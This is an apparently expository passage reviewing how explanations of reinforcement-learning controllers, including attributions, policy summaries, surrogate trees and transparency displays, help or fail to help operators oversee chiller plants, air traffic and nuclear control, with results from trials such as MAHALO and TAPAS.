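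Attribution is nearly as useful if the display shows an input's reading beside its share of the influence. If the display shows only that "wet-bulb temperature" was the main influence, the operator may find that sensible and not investigate further.

Reward decomposition could make oversight worse in this case. It would show a plausible saving calculated from the bad reading, and an operator who was about to intervene might leave the order alone as a result. The operator would see that the prediction was wrong when the water didn't cool, but by then the fans would already be wasting power. The prediction's uncertainty range would give no warning, because 15 °C is an ordinary reading and the networks' predictions would probably be similar.

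The ranking could change with a different fault. If all the sensors worked but the controller had learned to underestimate the fans' energy use, an attribution would look normal. But an experienced operator might notice in the reward decomposition that 20 kWh was far too little for fans running at that speed.

### Summaries of important states

A controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 actions a day, more than most operators could review. A policy summary selects a few situations and shows what the controller does in them. Septon and colleagues used a method called HIGHLIGHTS, which scores each state by the difference between its best and worst available actions:

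I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Researchers ran a trained controller for a simulated car 2,000 times, recorded what it did and selected the highest-scoring states. For Pac-Man, they used a variant that measures the gap between the best and second-best actions, and they left out states too similar to ones already selected.

The choice of formula affects what people see. Suppose the three actions available in one state are worth 10, 9 and −200. The original formula gives that state a score of 210, although a sensible controller only has to avoid one terrible option. The variant gives it a score of 1. Another state, with actions worth 10, −20 and −25, scores 35 under the original and 30 under the variant, so the formulas rank the two states in opposite orders. An operator who wants to know whether the controller avoids disasters would prefer the original. The variant is better for finding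 situations where only one action is good.

Summaries can prepare operators for unfamiliar behaviour, such as colder tower water in dry weather, before they see it on a shift. But both formulas use the controller's own estimates. If the controller wrongly rates a dangerous action nearly as highly as a safe one, the state gets a low score and is left out of the summary. Engineers can reduce this risk by adding situations that operators consider critical, whatever their scores. They also need to update the summary whenever retraining changes the policy.

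### Decision trees and readable policies

Qian and colleagues built surrogates, which are simple imitations of learned policies. They ran the trained policies for 1,000 episodes of each game and recorded the state and the chosen action at every step. For games that supplied images, they reduced each state to 16 numbers. They then fitted decision trees and two kinds of regression model to the records. Decision trees generally did best, and linear regression did worst in most cases.

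For the chiller plant, a small tree might contain the rule "if the wet-bulb temperature is below 18 °C and the load is above 60%, order 21 °C; otherwise order 24 °C". An operator could remember this rule and notice when the controller departed from it, but the departure might only be an error in the tree. At a wet-bulb temperature of 17 °C, the example controller orders 22.5 °C but the tree predicts 21 °C, so an operator who trusted the tree might override a correct action.

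Surrogates are also least reliable in unusual conditions. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, the compressed-air study, cautions that they may work well only where training data are plentiful. A stuck wet-bulb sensor creates combinations that normal records don't contain, such as a dry-air reading alongside warm condenser water and fans at full speed. The tree may respond to these very differently from the neural network, when the operator most needs an accurate explanation of the network's behaviour.

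Engineers can remove the mismatch by using the readable model to run the plant. They can train a decision tree or a formula as the policy from the start, or convert a trained network into one and install that. Brandner and Lucia take the same approach with chemical recipes, using reinforcement learning to tune only the parameters. The operator can then read exactly what the controller does, though the readable version may perform worse than the network.

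Readable rules still have limits. An operator can follow a tree with five branches but probably not one with 500. A rule also shows what the controller will do but not why, so the operator may not know the reason for an 18 °C threshold. Qian and colleagues used a language model to turn their simplified policies into prose. This could make a large tree easier to read, but somebody would have to check that the model hadn't dropped or altered a condition.

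### The compressed-air study

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, by Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, combines several of these methods in one industrial case. The case is a tool factory with three 30 kW compressors, two of them variable-speed. The controller's inputs are the air pressure, demand forecasts and the current load on each compressor. Its reward penalises electricity costs, excess pressure and switching compressors on and off too often.

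The researchers trained the controller in simulation, then tested it on demand recorded at the factory. On one representative day it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller, mainly by keeping the pressure lower. The pressure stayed below the 8-bar limit. One day of data is limited evidence for a lasting saving, and the researchers leave longer tests to future work.

They explained the policy in three steps. In the perturbation tests, they fixed the pressure at several values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. At lower pressures, the controller raised output as forecast demand rose, with a jump each time another compressor started.

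Next they calculated gradients for 800 random states. Pressure had the most influence in every configuration, usually followed by the first demand forecast.

Finally, they used SHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values. They examined average attributions, how each input's attribution changed with its value, and individual decisions at low, normal and high pressure. The patterns mostly made physical sense. Low pressure pushed the controller towards more compression, and low forecast demand pushed it towards less.

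SHAP and the gradients didn't always agree. With three compressors and three demand forecasts, SHAP ranked the load on one compressor above the first forecast, while the gradients ranked the forecast higher. Both could be right, because a gradient measures the effect of a small change and SHAP measures a contribution relative to a baseline. An operator who saw both rankings would need to know this to avoid mistaking the disagreement for a fault.

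SHAP also explained only the sum of the controller's outputs. If the controller moved some of the work from one compressor to an identical one, the sum would stay the same. The attributions therefore can't show why the controller started one compressor instead of another, which operators may well ask.

One test used a controller that had gone through only five rounds of training. SHAP ranked the load on one compressor as its most important input, ahead of pressure. Bezold and colleagues conclude that attributions are informative only if the controller has already learned a plausible strategy. But for an operator, this strange ranking could be the most useful explanation in the study. If it accurately described a bad controller, discarding it would deprive the operator of a warning.

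A plausible ranking is weaker evidence that a controller is good. A controller that responded to low pressure with twice the necessary output would still have pressure as its main input. The perturbation tests expose that kind of error better because they show the size of the response.

The researchers interpreted these explanations themselves. The paper reports no test with operators and no faulty actions for anyone to find. The study shows that engineers can use explanations to check a controller before installation, but it provides no evidence that the explanations would improve operators' overrides afterwards.

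### Faithfulness to the controller

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested the faithfulness of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a controller's output. They found 46 claims about the behaviour of learned game players that researchers had based on such maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested this kind of claim by changing the games. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a gap in the wall of bricks, which seems to show that the player has learned to aim for it. When the researchers moved the gap sideways, the highlighting didn't reliably move with it. The map seemed to depend partly on where the gap was on the screen.

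In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers fixed the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. These changes harmed the player's results to different degrees, but the highlighting stayed almost the same. The researchers also found no meaningful link between how close an enemy was and how strongly the maps highlighted it, although the maps had seemed to show one. They concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about a controller but can't confirm them.

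These results don't transfer directly to a chiller plant. A plant controller usually works with named readings, so nobody has to guess which object a patch of pixels represents. But people can still read too much into attributions. If an attribution shows that the wet-bulb reading affects the setpoint, the controller may have learned only that low wet-bulb readings and low setpoints often occurred together in its training data, not how dry air helps cooling towers.

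Atrey and colleagues recommend turning such interpretations into claims that an experiment could disprove. For the chiller controller, engineers could predict that it will set a lower water temperature whenever the air is drier, then change the weather in a simulator and let all the other readings respond. Changing only the wet-bulb reading would instead test how the controller behaves when that sensor is wrong. An operator would benefit from knowing both results.

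Newer methods address some of these weaknesses. The 2025 framework by Beechey and colleagues defines exactly what each attribution explains and derives the attribution from explicit rules, such as giving equal credit to readings that contribute equally. This makes the calculation less arbitrary, but people can still draw the wrong conclusion from the result.

Tracking attributions over time could help explain controllers that change. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning* (Van Zijl, 2022) applied SHAP to a simulated flight controller that adapts during flight. It tracked how strongly the controller's commands depended on each input before and after a fault made the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, 25% less effective. In a plant, a sudden shift in these dependencies could prompt an engineer to check what had changed, but it wouldn't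 show whether the new behaviour was better or worse.

### Accurate explanations of wrong estimates

Even a faithful explanation can accompany a bad action. Suppose dirt has built up inside the chillers, so that colder condenser water now cuts chiller power by only 10 kW instead of 50. The controller hasn't learned this and still estimates a net saving of 30 kW. The reward decomposition correctly shows the estimates behind the decision, but the plant uses 10 kW more than it would have at 24 °C.

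The prediction attributions of Beechey and colleagues have the same limitation by design. They divide the controller's estimate of its future reward among the input readings, and the framework explicitly distinguishes this estimate from the actual future reward. If the estimate is wrong, the attributions show which readings led to it. That could help an engineer trace the error, but an operator could easily mistake the attributions for evidence that the estimate is right.

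Lemos found a smaller example in the simulated jet. When the aircraft was far above its minimum altitude, the altitude part of the reward sometimes favoured a command that would take the aircraft closer to that limit. The effect was too small to decide the action, and Lemos suggests that the controller had learned to avoid descending only when it was near the limit. The total can therefore lead to a reasonable action even when one part makes no sense, and a pilot who saw that part on a display might lose confidence in a sound command.

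Engineers need measurements from the plant to check estimates like these. If the chiller plant meters its fans and chillers separately, they can compare the predicted changes of +20 kW for the fans and −50 kW for the chillers with the measured changes. One hour of data is weak evidence because the load and the weather also change. If the measured chiller saving stayed near 10 kW over several weeks of similar conditions, that would show that the controller's estimate was wrong, even if the display had explained it faithfully.

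## What should the operator's display show, and when?

Unlike an engineer, who can spend an afternoon checking an attribution against plant records, an operator often has only minutes or seconds to decide whether to let an action stand, while also watching the rest of the plant. The display has to help the operator notice a harmful action, judge it and replace it in that time.

### Three levels of transparency

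*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, presents a prominent scheme for deciding what to show. It builds on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which is what a person knows about a changing environment. Endsley described three stages: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. The scheme matches each stage with information about the automated system. Level 1 covers the system's current goal, state and proposed action. Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints and trade-offs it took into account. Level 3 covers its predicted outcome and the uncertainty of that prediction.

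On a screen for the chiller plant whose learned controller orders condenser water at 21 °C instead of the usual 24 °C, the levels might look like this:

| Level | On the screen | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal and action | Goal: lowest energy use. Condenser water: set to 21 °C, now 22.4 °C. Usual setpoint: 24 °C | Notice the unusual setpoint |
| 2. Reasons | Dry air (wet-bulb reading 15 °C). Colder water costs 20 kW at the fans and saves 50 kW at the chillers | Compare the reading with the weather |
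| 3. Outcome and uncertainty | Water at 21 °C within 15 minutes. Net saving of 20 to 40 kW over the next hour | Compare the prediction with the meters |

Level 1 needs no explanation method, because the controller's orders are already in the building management system. Attributions, reward decomposition and counterfactuals supply level 2, and the controller's predictions supply level 3.

Each stage in Endsley's theory builds on the one before, but an operator doesn't always need all three levels of transparency. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough when time is short. In the chiller plant, that would remove the wet-bulb reading from the screen, so the operator would lose the best chance of noticing that the sensor was stuck before the water failed to cool.

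Chen and colleagues also reviewed research on how people read uncertainty. Raising the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks like a small improvement, although it cuts failures from one in 20 to one in 100. They recommend ranges and graphics over numerical probabilities. They also advise designers of military displays to show the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people handle information about losses poorly. That advice is doubtful for an operator whose job is to catch failures, since "95% likely to stay within the limit" may draw attention away from the other 5%.

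The scheme covers what to display, but not how to make sure it is true. If the wet-bulb sensor stuck at 15 °C on a humid day, everything in the table except the measured water temperature would look the same as on a dry day.

### Displays that show the constraints of the problem

Designers can instead display the limits that physics and safety rules place on any action, whether the operator or the controller proposes it. This approach, called ecological interface design, lets an operator check an action without relying on the controller's explanation of it.

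The solution space diagram does this for air traffic. Borst, Visser and colleagues describe how it works in *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection and Resolution*. Suppose aircraft A is flying north at 240 knots. Aircraft B is 30 nautical miles to the north-east at the same altitude, flying west at the same speed. Aircraft at the same altitude must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart, but these two will reach the same point in just over five minutes.

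The diagram is a ring around aircraft A. Direction from the centre represents heading and distance from the centre represents speed, so the ring's inner and outer edges mark the slowest and fastest speeds A can fly. An arrow from the centre shows A's present heading and speed. A shaded triangle covers every combination of heading and speed that would bring A too close to aircraft B if B kept flying straight. When the tip of the arrow is inside the triangle, the aircraft are in conflict, and the air traffic controller has to turn A or change its speed to move the tip out.

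The computer shades a velocity v_A for aircraft A when

angle between (v_A − v_B) and the line from A to B < arcsin(R/d)

where v_B is B's velocity, R is the required separation and d is the present distance. Here the limit is arcsin(5/30), or 9.6°. At A's current speed, the triangle covers every heading from 19° left to 19° right of its present course. If a learned controller proposed a 10° right turn, the arrow would still end inside the triangle. A 25° right turn would take it out and send A behind B. The air traffic controller can see this without knowing anything about how the learned controller chose the turn.

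Each further aircraft adds a triangle, and the unshaded area shows the remaining options. The diagram also shows why experienced air traffic controllers usually send a slower aircraft behind a faster one. In Borst and colleagues' example, the unshaded area is larger on that side and a small turn is enough to reach it. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), participants in the MAHALO project could use the same kind of diagram to adjust the system's advice or work out their own solution.

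The diagram doesn't show whether aircraft B will turn or which of the safe options is best. It may also help only while it is on the screen. Borst and colleagues trained 16 students to resolve conflicts, half of them with the diagram, then tested everyone on an ordinary radar display. Overall performance didn't differ significantly between the groups, although those who had trained with the diagram seemed to reflect more before acting.

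A chiller plant could have a simpler version. Suppose its towers can't cool water to less than about 4 °C above the wet-bulb temperature. A display could draw a temperature scale and shade the part the towers can't reach. On the dry day, with a wet-bulb temperature of 15 °C, it would shade everything below 19 °C, and the order for 21 °C would fall outside the shading. On the humid day, when the true wet-bulb temperature is 21 °C, it would shade everything below 25 °C, and the operator would see that the fans couldn't cool the water to 21 °C. But this works only if the display gets the humid day's wet-bulb temperature from another source, such as a weather service. If it used the stuck sensor, the impossible order would look achievable.

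Operators could rely on constraint displays more for spotting impossible or forbidden actions than for spotting wasteful ones. Whether two aircraft will pass too close depends on geometry, but whether colder water saves energy depends on the condition of the fans and chillers. To show energy savings, the display would need a model of the plant, which could be as wrong as the learned controller's.

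### Seconds, minutes and hours

In the MUFASA experiment, air traffic controllers had 15 seconds to answer a suggestion and took about five. At four words a second, they could have read about 20 words in those five seconds, with no time left to look at the traffic.

In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues asked Spanish air traffic controllers what they needed from a learned system that updated its solutions every 30 seconds. The controllers mainly wanted to know which aircraft were in conflict, how soon the conflict would occur, how close the aircraft would get, what the best solution was, and when the flight should return to its planned route. These are facts about the traffic or the proposed action, not reasons for choosing it. In Chen and colleagues' terms, they belong to levels 1 and 3.

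People with more time won't necessarily read more. Valle and colleagues also tested a system that planned flight delays a day ahead. It provided decision trees explaining individual delays and a record of how the solution developed at each step of the calculation. The planners said they wouldn't consult that much detail in daily work, though it would probably be useful for training and certification.

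The chiller controller in the trials by Luo and colleagues issued twelve values at each five-minute step. If an operator needed 30 seconds to read the explanation for each value, reading all twelve would take six minutes, longer than the step. Reading even one explanation per step would take 2.4 hours a day. Operators could realistically read the reasons for an occasional surprising setpoint, but not for routine ones.

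In a heating network, a display may be more useful if it explains the day's plan for the storage tank rather than each command. The Darmstadt controller issued a command every three minutes, but filling or emptying a tank affects the supply for hours. The display would show how full the tank should be over the rest of the day, alongside the expected demand, and give reasons when the plan changed. The Darmstadt controller did not use demand forecasts, so engineers would have to simulate its future behaviour to produce such a plan.

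### When to show an explanation

The simplest option is to show an explanation when the operator asks for one. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend letting air traffic controllers choose what they see and when. Explanations on request don't distract operators who don't want them, but operators will usually ask only about actions that already look odd. An operator who isn't thinking about the weather, for example, probably won't question an order for 21 °C water on a humid day.

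Cocchioni and colleagues also recommend more transparency when the system's approach differs from the person's. In a plant, the fallback controller can calculate its own setpoint from the same readings at every step, so the display could open an explanation whenever the learned controller's setpoint differed from it by more than 2 °C. However, Luo and colleagues' controller often set the water colder than the rules did, so the same explanation would keep appearing. Engineers could suppress it once operators knew the reason, but then it would also be missing on the day the sensor stuck.

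Explaining every action near a limit has a similar drawback. Controllers often save energy by running close to their limits, so the display might show explanations for most of the day. It could be better to show an explanation when a measurement doesn't match the prediction. If the display had predicted that the water would reach 21 °C within 15 minutes, and it was still at 25 °C after that time, the display could alert the operator and show the readings behind the order. The plant would have wasted energy for 15 minutes, but the operator would get the alert without having to suspect a problem first.

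The controller's internal calculations offer other possible triggers. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study that imagines a supervised trial in London's airspace, lists several:

- a sudden drop in the reward the controller expects
- uncertainty about which action to choose
- traffic unlike anything in its training data

Any of these signals could prompt the operator to supervise more closely or return to manual control. According to the case study, a lower expected reward doesn't mean that the controller will fail, and researchers would first have to establish how the signal relates to safety. The trial is hypothetical, so it provides no evidence that people would respond well to these warnings. In the chiller plant, the third signal might reveal the stuck sensor, which produces an unusual combination of readings.

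### Explanations built around the decision to intervene

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, start from the decision itself. In their model, a person can take over from the controller at any step, stays in control for h steps and pays a cost c for each takeover. The best policy for taking over maximises the total reward after those costs. For a single decision, this means that a takeover is worthwhile when

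(expected reward with a takeover now) − (expected reward without one) > c

Suppose that taking over the chiller plant for an hour takes the operator effort worth 10 kWh. If returning to 24 °C would save 40 kWh on the day the sensor sticks, the operator should take over. On the dry day, the same takeover would waste 30 kWh as well as the effort.

The operator can't calculate this without knowing where the controller performs badly. Menkes and colleagues doubt that people can read an explanation of each state and act on it in real time, so they show operators a summary of the controller's behaviour before work starts. A program builds the summary by searching past episodes for the few that best represent the policy. In the version they tested, it trains a simple model on each candidate summary and measures how well that model predicts the controller's actions in other episodes.

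They tested summaries of five episodes on 160 people, using a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane its policy used only one action, either accelerating or braking. After watching a summary, participants saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. The researchers analysed only the five pairs that had a correct answer. Participants who had seen a high-scoring summary chose correctly more often than those who had seen a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

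Participants had to choose one scene from each pair, so a general eagerness to intervene couldn't raise their scores. The result is therefore evidence that they were better at telling the scenes apart. But the test had no group without a summary, and it didn't measure how often people would take over needlessly or whether they would notice the problem in a moving car. The scoring method they used is also questionable, because it rewards summaries for predicting the policy in general. Menkes and colleagues themselves argue that a summary for this purpose shouldn't aim to reproduce the whole policy, since many actions on an open road make no difference to safety.

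*Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs by itself in safe situations and calls on a human "co-decider" in critical ones. To decide which situations are critical, the researchers run a simulation from a given state, then repeat it with several random actions at the start. The average loss of reward measures how harmful mistakes would be at that point. The safety margin is the number of such mistakes the controller could make before the expected loss exceeds a limit the user sets.

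These simulations are too slow to repeat at every step, so the researchers run them in advance and record how the results relate to a quick estimate. The estimate is the gap between the controller's best and worst expected rewards, similar to the measure used in the HIGHLIGHTS policy summaries. In Beamrider, a spaceship game, it was 23.4 with an obstacle approaching and 2.95 with no immediate danger. While the controller runs, the program calculates only this estimate and looks up the safety margin in a table.

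Woods and colleagues cite earlier work on Beamrider in which reviewing the 5% of decisions with the lowest safety margins could have prevented 47% of the player's losses. If that carried over to a chiller plant, an operator would need to review about 14 of the day's 288 steps. But the 47% doesn't measure how many losses people actually prevented. Woods and colleagues presented examples from the game and left trials with people for later.

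A low safety margin shows that a mistake would have serious consequences, but it doesn't show whether the controller is making one. With the quick estimate, as with HIGHLIGHTS, a controller that misjudges the danger might never alert the operator. A stuck sensor that wastes a little electricity all afternoon might also never count as critical.

### The case for showing less

Extra information can worsen oversight even when it is accurate. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment with RoboLeader, a program that recommended route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. One group of participants saw only the recommendation; a second also saw a reason for it, such as dense fog ahead; and a third saw the recommendation, the reason, and how old the information was, such as one hour.

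When participants knew little about the alternative route, giving the reason improved their route choices and made them less likely to accept recommendations uncritically. When the display also gave the age of the information, results were about as poor as with no reason at all. Participants reported less trust with the reason alone than in either of the other two conditions, so a designer who relied on trust ratings would have rejected the display that led to the best route choices.

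The review suggests that a report's age was hard to interpret. An hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog had since cleared or thickened. Operators may still need to know when a reading is stale, but with only a timestamp they have to work out what its age means. A message such as "Wet-bulb reading unchanged for three hours" would point much more directly to a stuck sensor.

More transparency doesn't always increase workload. The same review describes two studies of a program that planned missions for unmanned vehicles. In both, participants made the best decisions with the most transparent display and reported no extra workload, but in the second they took longer to respond. That delay might not matter in a heating network, but it could use up most of the time available to separate two aircraft.

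Where the information appears also matters. Valle and colleagues first put the learned system's advice on a second screen, so air traffic controllers had to look away from the radar. They later moved it onto the radar screen, which participants found very useful. Participants also liked being able to hide columns they didn't need, and preferred to see one solution by default, with the option to look for others.

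## What happened when air traffic controllers and plant operators were given more transparency?

In the European MAHALO project, researchers gave professional air traffic controllers advice from a partly learned system and varied how much the display revealed about it. More informative displays didn't lead the controllers to accept more of the advice. If anything, they accepted slightly less. Licensed nuclear crews performed better in two simulator experiments when they could see what the plant's conventional automation was doing. There was no such benefit in a third experiment, in which the automation carried out operating procedures by itself.

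### How MAHALO varied the advice and the display

Westin and colleagues ran the trial with 34 air traffic controllers but excluded two from the analysis because of errors in their data. Of the remaining 32, the 18 in Italy averaged 21 years of experience and the 14 in Sweden averaged 16.5.

Each participant first resolved 36 conflicts unaided, working through six traffic scenarios six times each. In every scenario, two aircraft at the same altitude were heading for the same point. Four to six weeks later, the participants supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic, detected conflicts and proposed a new heading for one of the aircraft. The researchers had used the participants' earlier solutions to prepare some of this advice.

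The proposals came from three models. The personal model was meant to solve a conflict as each participant would have. The researchers had hoped to train a neural network for each person but had too little data, so they based the personal advice on patterns in each participant's earlier solutions. The group model was a neural network trained by supervised learning on the participants' own decisions. It used 720 solutions in Italy and, in Sweden, 1,296 from both countries.

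Only the third model, the optimised one, used reinforcement learning, and even there a conventional algorithm calculated the turns. It treated other aircraft as electric charges that repel and the destination as one that attracts. The learned part mainly adjusted two of the algorithm's settings, the distance to keep between aircraft and how far ahead to act. The researchers trained it to keep aircraft safely separated with as little detour as possible, without considering the participants' preferences.

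There were also three displays. The simplest showed a line in the advised direction. The second added the solution space diagram, which shades the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The third added a written explanation that included the target separation, the distance at which the two aircraft should pass each other.

Every participant saw two of the traffic scenarios with all nine combinations of model and display, for a total of 18 runs. They could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. Participants in Sweden could also reject the advice and move the other aircraft. The simulator then paused while they rated how much they agreed with the advice, how similar it was to their own solution and how well they understood it.

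### The advice mattered more than the display

Transparency had no significant effect when averaged over the three kinds of advice. For acceptance, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Westin and colleagues compared all nine combinations at once. That test can show that some combinations differ, but it can't isolate the effect of the display. The follow-up comparisons they report are between models.

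The models did make a difference, though in opposite directions at the two sites. In one scenario, where the aircraft converged at an angle of 68°, participants changed the advised separation by these average amounts, in nautical miles:

| Site | Personal advice | Group advice | Optimised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

Participants in Italy changed the optimised advice significantly less than the personal or group advice, while participants in Sweden changed it most. The differences between individual models weren't significant in that scenario, but in the other one, where the aircraft converged at 134°, the Swedish participants changed optimised advice significantly more than the other two kinds.

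A likely reason is that the "optimised" advice differed between the two sites, where the researchers had given the learning program different options. In Italy it proposed a small turn of about 15° only 20 seconds into the run, with a target separation of 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles, depending on the scenario. In Sweden it proposed a turn after 96 to 114 seconds, with a target separation of 10.5 or 10.7 nautical miles.

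The personal advice also had problems. Most participants varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much, and the researchers had only six solutions per person for each scenario. In the Italian 68° scenario, participants who saw the simplest display rated the optimised advice as closer to their own preferred solution than the advice built to imitate them. That result is weak evidence about whether people prefer their own strategy, because the model had evidently failed to capture that strategy.

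### Transparency can expose a disagreement

The display had its clearest effect in the Italian 134° scenario. Agreement with group advice was higher with the fullest display than with the simplest, while agreement with personal and optimised advice was lower.

Westin and colleagues think the fuller displays made it easier for participants to see the target separation and compare it with the margin they preferred. Someone who likes aircraft to pass 10 nautical miles apart might accept a heading line without realising that the system's target is 7. If the display states the figure, that person has a reason to change the heading, while someone who prefers 7 may feel reassured.

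The researchers split the participants at each site into two halves by how close their average separation in the first session had been to the target of the optimised advice. In the Italian 134° scenario with the fullest display, the closer half changed the advised separation by a median of 0 nautical miles and the other half by 2.57. The corresponding medians in Sweden were 1.05 and 3.24.

In the Italian 68° scenario, when the display showed only a heading line, the half of participants whose preferences were further from the target agreed with the advice more than the closer half did. With the fullest display, the closer half agreed more, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. This is roughly what one would expect if some participants had been agreeing with the advice because they couldn't see its target.

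These results call for caution because the two halves weren't sharply different groups. In the Italian 134° scenario, the closer half had preferences within 1.0 nautical mile of the target, and the other half began at 1.1. The analysis also allowed 84 comparisons (seven measures, three displays, two scenarios and two sites). About four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if there were no real effects, and Westin and colleagues report eleven that passed. The difference between 0 and 2.57 nautical miles is among the hardest to dismiss as chance (p < 0.001), while several others fall just under the threshold.

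The researchers argue that transparency should help operators understand the system well enough to decide whether its solution suits the situation, and that better understanding won't necessarily produce more agreement. If they are right, a fall in acceptance can mean that the display is working as intended. Understanding is a more sensible aim than acceptance, but it makes the results harder to judge, because a participant who understands the advice and changes it may be improving it, making it worse or substituting a personal preference.

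In the Swedish 134° scenario, both halves of the group reduced the separation. A cut of 3.24 nautical miles from a target of 10.5 leaves about 7.3, still well above the 5-mile minimum. The aircraft would probably fly a shorter detour but have less room for error. Whether such an override was needless depends on how much the extra margin is worth, and the trial had no agreed value for it.

The evidence that the fuller displays improved understanding is also thin. Cocchioni and colleagues, who drew up design guidelines from MAHALO and a related project, say that more transparency improves understanding of the system and the situation. Participants' ratings in the trial don't show this, perhaps because they had little room to rise. In Sweden, with only the heading line, the middle half of the ratings already lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale for four of the six combinations of scenario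 and model. A heading change that avoids another aircraft may need little explaining to someone with 20 years' experience. The ratings also record how well participants felt they understood the advice, and nobody tested whether they did.

### MAHALO measured acceptance of safe advice

The published design includes no deliberately unsafe advice. The optimised model was designed to keep aircraft at least 6.6 nautical miles apart, and the other two models drew on solutions by working professionals. The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, discusses badly functioning automation only as a "thought experiment", in which transparency should lower acceptance.

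The trial therefore can't show whether any of the displays helped people catch errors. It also can't reliably measure how often participants overrode advice needlessly, since they might have had good reasons to change safe advice.

The study was also limited by its narrow range of situations. Participants saw the same two conflicts nine times each, although the researchers varied the order of the runs to reduce the effects of learning and boredom. By the later runs, some may have settled on a solution before the advice appeared. Both conflicts involved only two aircraft, and every proposal moved only one of them. According to CORDIS, this goes against the habits of air traffic controllers who prefer to turn both aircraft slightly.

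Cocchioni and colleagues report that the benefits in the two projects were greatest when advice closely matched the person's own approach and came with little transparency. They add that transparency isn't necessarily required as long as the system is effective. That may be correct for acceptance. But operators supervise a system because it may stop being effective, and a trial in which the advice is always safe can't show how little information they need to notice when that happens.

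The related project, ARTIMATION, was small, and its findings were broadly similar. Eleven professional air traffic controllers and ten students spent an hour resolving conflicts in a simple simulator. The displays showed only a machine-learning system's chosen solution, a heat map of possible solutions, or an explanation that presented the data as a story. According to Cocchioni and colleagues, the professionals were less optimistic than the students that the visual explanations would improve performance. Participants thought greater transparency would be more useful for planning, when controllers have more time.

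### TAPAS: trust through use, and failures that professionals noticed

Valle and colleagues tried out two deep reinforcement learning systems from a project called TAPAS with Spanish staff. One system planned flight delays, and the other resolved conflicts in flight. The researchers collected opinions through observation, questionnaires and discussions, but did not run a controlled comparison between displays. The results are useful mainly for showing what the staff objected to.

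In the delay planner, each flight was a separate learning agent. At every ten-minute step of a simulated day, an agent could add up to ten minutes to its ground delay, until the delay reached a maximum. Human planners normally deal with one overloaded sector of airspace at a time, but the system dealt with all of them together, so in advisory mode the planners had to accept the whole solution or none of it.

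More information about each flight's delay wouldn't have fixed that problem, because the planners wanted to see the effect on each sector and totals such as the number of flights affected. They also wanted assurance that the system wouldn't favour particular airlines or countries. They didn't reject its unfamiliar approach, as long as its rules were fair.

The planners' trust in an existing program is some of the more direct evidence that people can trust an opaque system. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, uses an algorithm called CASA to allocate delays automatically. CASA is a black box to the planners, but they trust it because it solves the problem. They thought the new system could also run with few explanations if it proved effective in continued use. The comparison has limits, since CASA is an established tool and planners working a day ahead have some time to correct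 a poor plan, while an air traffic controller with two converging aircraft has much less.

The conflict-resolution system's designers relied on showing the conflict and the possible solutions clearly, and didn't add a separate program to generate explanations. The system had learned from a year of flights in Barcelona's airspace, and the participants used it in two sectors controlled from Madrid. When they disagreed with its choice, they still tended to accept it if it solved the conflict. Most said that more information wouldn't necessarily have changed their understanding, because they had little time and could rely on their own experience.

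Some of the participants' complaints were about the advice itself. They wanted the system to consider an aircraft's performance, such as its maximum altitude, and basic rules of the job. An explanation might have made these omissions easier to spot, but the engineers would still have had to correct them.

In some TAPAS runs under direct control, the researchers made the conflict-resolution system malfunction, a test that MAHALO lacked. In each of these runs, the participant detected the problem, took over and resolved the remaining conflicts. This is encouraging, but Valle and colleagues don't report the number of runs, how subtle the faults were, or how often participants took over from a system that was working properly. They also didn't repeat the test with a plainer display, so it's unclear whether the transparent interface helped.

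Valle and colleagues had expected the participants to succeed because they were well trained. The participants worried that if they spent most of their time monitoring, they would lose the skill to take over in a complex situation as the years passed. A three-day exercise with people who still control traffic by hand can't test that concern.

The researchers conclude that users need trust in the system more than they need explanations, and that trust grows as people watch it perform. They found that showing the impact of a solution before the decision seemed more valuable than explaining how the system had reached it. This plausibly describes what professionals want, but their preferences don't show which display would have helped them detect a fault. Seeing a system perform well can also lead people to keep trusting it after it has begun to fail.

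### Nuclear crews and conventional automation

The nuclear experiments did not use these learned systems. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested conventional automation with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the plant's systems and control room in enough detail for crews to run it as they would a real plant.

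In the first two experiments, crews benefited from displays that revealed the automation acting on individual components. This automation included controllers, protection functions and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold. In the third experiment, the automation carried out the steps of operating procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the earlier benefits didn't appear.

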